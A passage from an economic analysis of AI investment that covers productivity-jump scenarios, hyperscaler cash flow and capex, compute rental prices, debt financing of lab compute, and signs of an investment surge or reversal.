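Companies would lose money on this investment if productivity in the AI sector had risen by less than a factor of 2.7.

Wachter and Wachter next consider more jumps of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030, which gives three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP growth by 2030 | AI share of output | Later investment per year |
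|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

In the moderate scenario, productivity does rise, but investment still falls to less than half of the $1,090 billion expected for 2027 because companies have built what they need and only have to replace it. A steep fall in capex would therefore not prove that AI had failed.

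The factor of 2.7 depends heavily on the estimate for 2027, a year for which no company had issued a formal forecast. Applying the same method to 2024–2026 alone gives a factor of about 2.0. The 50% chances are also an assumption, which Wachter and Wachter chose because they represent the greatest possible uncertainty. The 2022 baseline includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and a smaller baseline would give a larger jump.

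The most serious problem, which Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, is that managers may be wrong or may be racing each other. In the race between two cloud companies described earlier, each invested $40 billion although the market's total profit didn't grow, so the method would show a productivity gain where there was none. Wachter and Wachter also tried treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required jump then ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This suggests each company expects a lot from AI, but they can't all be the only survivor.

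Their work also helps explain why bond yields have stayed low. They estimate long-run growth at about 7% a year on average, with a wide range of outcomes. Even if AI made up almost the whole economy, the risk-free interest rate would rise by only about half a percentage point at their central level of risk aversion, because uncertainty leads people to save more. The extra return that investors demand on shares would rise by about three points. The 7% probably overstates the growth investors expect, because it is based on the low dividends that American companies pay relative to their share prices and ignores share buybacks, which Nvidia and others use to return much of their cash.

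### Less cash and less room to switch

The hyperscalers could pay for the first surge out of their own profits, but by late 2026 they had much less to spare. According to Fitzgerald, their combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. They had about 10 cents of free cash flow for every dollar of capex, compared with 57 cents the year before. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and the cost of stocking AI chips for sale.

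The overhang that Jones described in 2020 is largely gone, but the companies still plan to spend more. Amazon's chief executive told analysts, "We can fund this plan", and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

Much of that money is already committed. Google alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, almost 15 times the four companies' combined free cash flow. Commitments like these keep spending high for a while but make sudden changes of plan harder. They also force new buyers to compete for chips and power that other companies have reserved.

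In 2023 companies could buy AI chips quickly by putting off purchases of ordinary servers. They now have little room to do this, because CreditSights estimates that AI accounted for about three-quarters of capex in 2026. Moving the remaining quarter to AI would raise AI spending by only about a third.

More spending might therefore raise the price of compute before it raises the amount available. Suppose buyers increase their budgets by 70% in a year when suppliers can deliver only 30% more compute. The average price rises by 31%, and $40 of every extra $70 goes to higher prices. Something like this seems to have happened in early 2026, when the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI. The price rise may not have lasted, since StrictlyVC's newsletter later cited a report of falling chip prices.

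Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive to use if demand for tokens keeps growing about three times as fast as supply. Ordinary users would then switch to smaller models, and labs would work harder on efficiency.

### Where more money or compute could come from

Lenders could replace some of the missing cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined a $50 billion building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The paper found nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of which lenders arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

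About $34.5 billion of the debt is for Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money in stages, buys the chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold to recover money, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the loans. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google provides similar support if the company renting them can't pay.

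Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't, which gives some idea of how they see the risk. Their willingness to lend the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support is good evidence that a lab can borrow against its own prospects. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts of similar projects by 2028, which would cost roughly $700 billion at the first project's price.

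Epoch AI reached this conclusion in August 2026, before the November sell-off, when investors began to worry about this kind of debt. Broadcom's support, like Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI, is also least reliable in a general slump. Epoch AI is probably right about a lab whose sales are growing as fast as Anthropic's, but a weaker lab might not get the same terms.

Governments could also provide money, since even 1% of American GDP would be more than $300 billion a year. But they would buy chips from the same factories as everyone else, and new factories would take years to build. A government that wanted more compute quickly would have to take chips from other buyers or pay more for them.

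The quickest way for a leading lab to get more compute is to take over existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and those inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller labs and other uses. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips. The deal gave Anthropic capacity without the wait for a new data center, but it didn't add to the world's supply of compute.

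Anthropic and OpenAI are already growing faster than their suppliers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling every year. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the two companies started with 20% of the world's compute and increased it a third faster than everyone else, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

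The next surge could therefore be fast at one or two labs and slow everywhere else, though even the fast labs would be limited by their share of the world's compute. Davidson's example of the largest realistic training run used 30% of the world's compute for four months. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI compute for training, research and customers combined.

### Early signs of a surge or a reversal

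The table lists the signs in the order they appeared after ChatGPT's launch, with what would count as a similar sign now.

| Sign | After ChatGPT | A similar sign now |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden public use | A million users within a week | A new product that spreads as fast, or labs turning customers away |
| Changes of staff and partners | Google moved staff within three weeks, and Microsoft invested in OpenAI within two months | Companies dropping projects to copy a competitor, or renting out their compute to one |
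| Chip orders | Nvidia's forecast, after almost six months | Forecasts from Nvidia and Broadcom well above what analysts expect, and rising rental prices |
| Warnings to investors | Microsoft, after more than six months | Forecasts for 2027 that exceed the trillion dollars Fitzgerald expects |
| Recorded spending | Microsoft's in late 2023, and all four companies' in 2024 | Yearly growth clearly above 70% after allowing for component prices |

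Rental prices and the interest rates on labs' debt deserve the most attention, because both can change within days. If labs could borrow at close to 5.75% without a supplier's support, it would mean lenders had become much more confident in them. Higher rental prices alone aren't enough evidence of a surge, because a memory shortage can also raise them.

A reversal would probably show first in lending. Lenders would ask for more than 8.5% or refuse to lend without a guarantee, and labs that depend on outside money would start using exit clauses like the one in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. Chip rental prices would fall while chips stood idle. If prices fell while data centres were still full, that would be much less worrying, because supply might just have caught up with demand.

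Company forecasts would come next, and they are easy to misread. Microsoft, for example, cut its forecast in October 2026 because of late deliveries. It had earlier signalled slower growth in spending and then reversed course. A cut would mean more if several companies made one in the same quarter and said customers were ordering less.

Recorded capex would probably fall last. Companies have to pay for much of what they have ordered, so their spending could keep rising for several quarters after demand weakened. The amount of compute in use could grow for even longer because, as Epoch AI points out, the total keeps rising for years even if companies buy the same amount each year.
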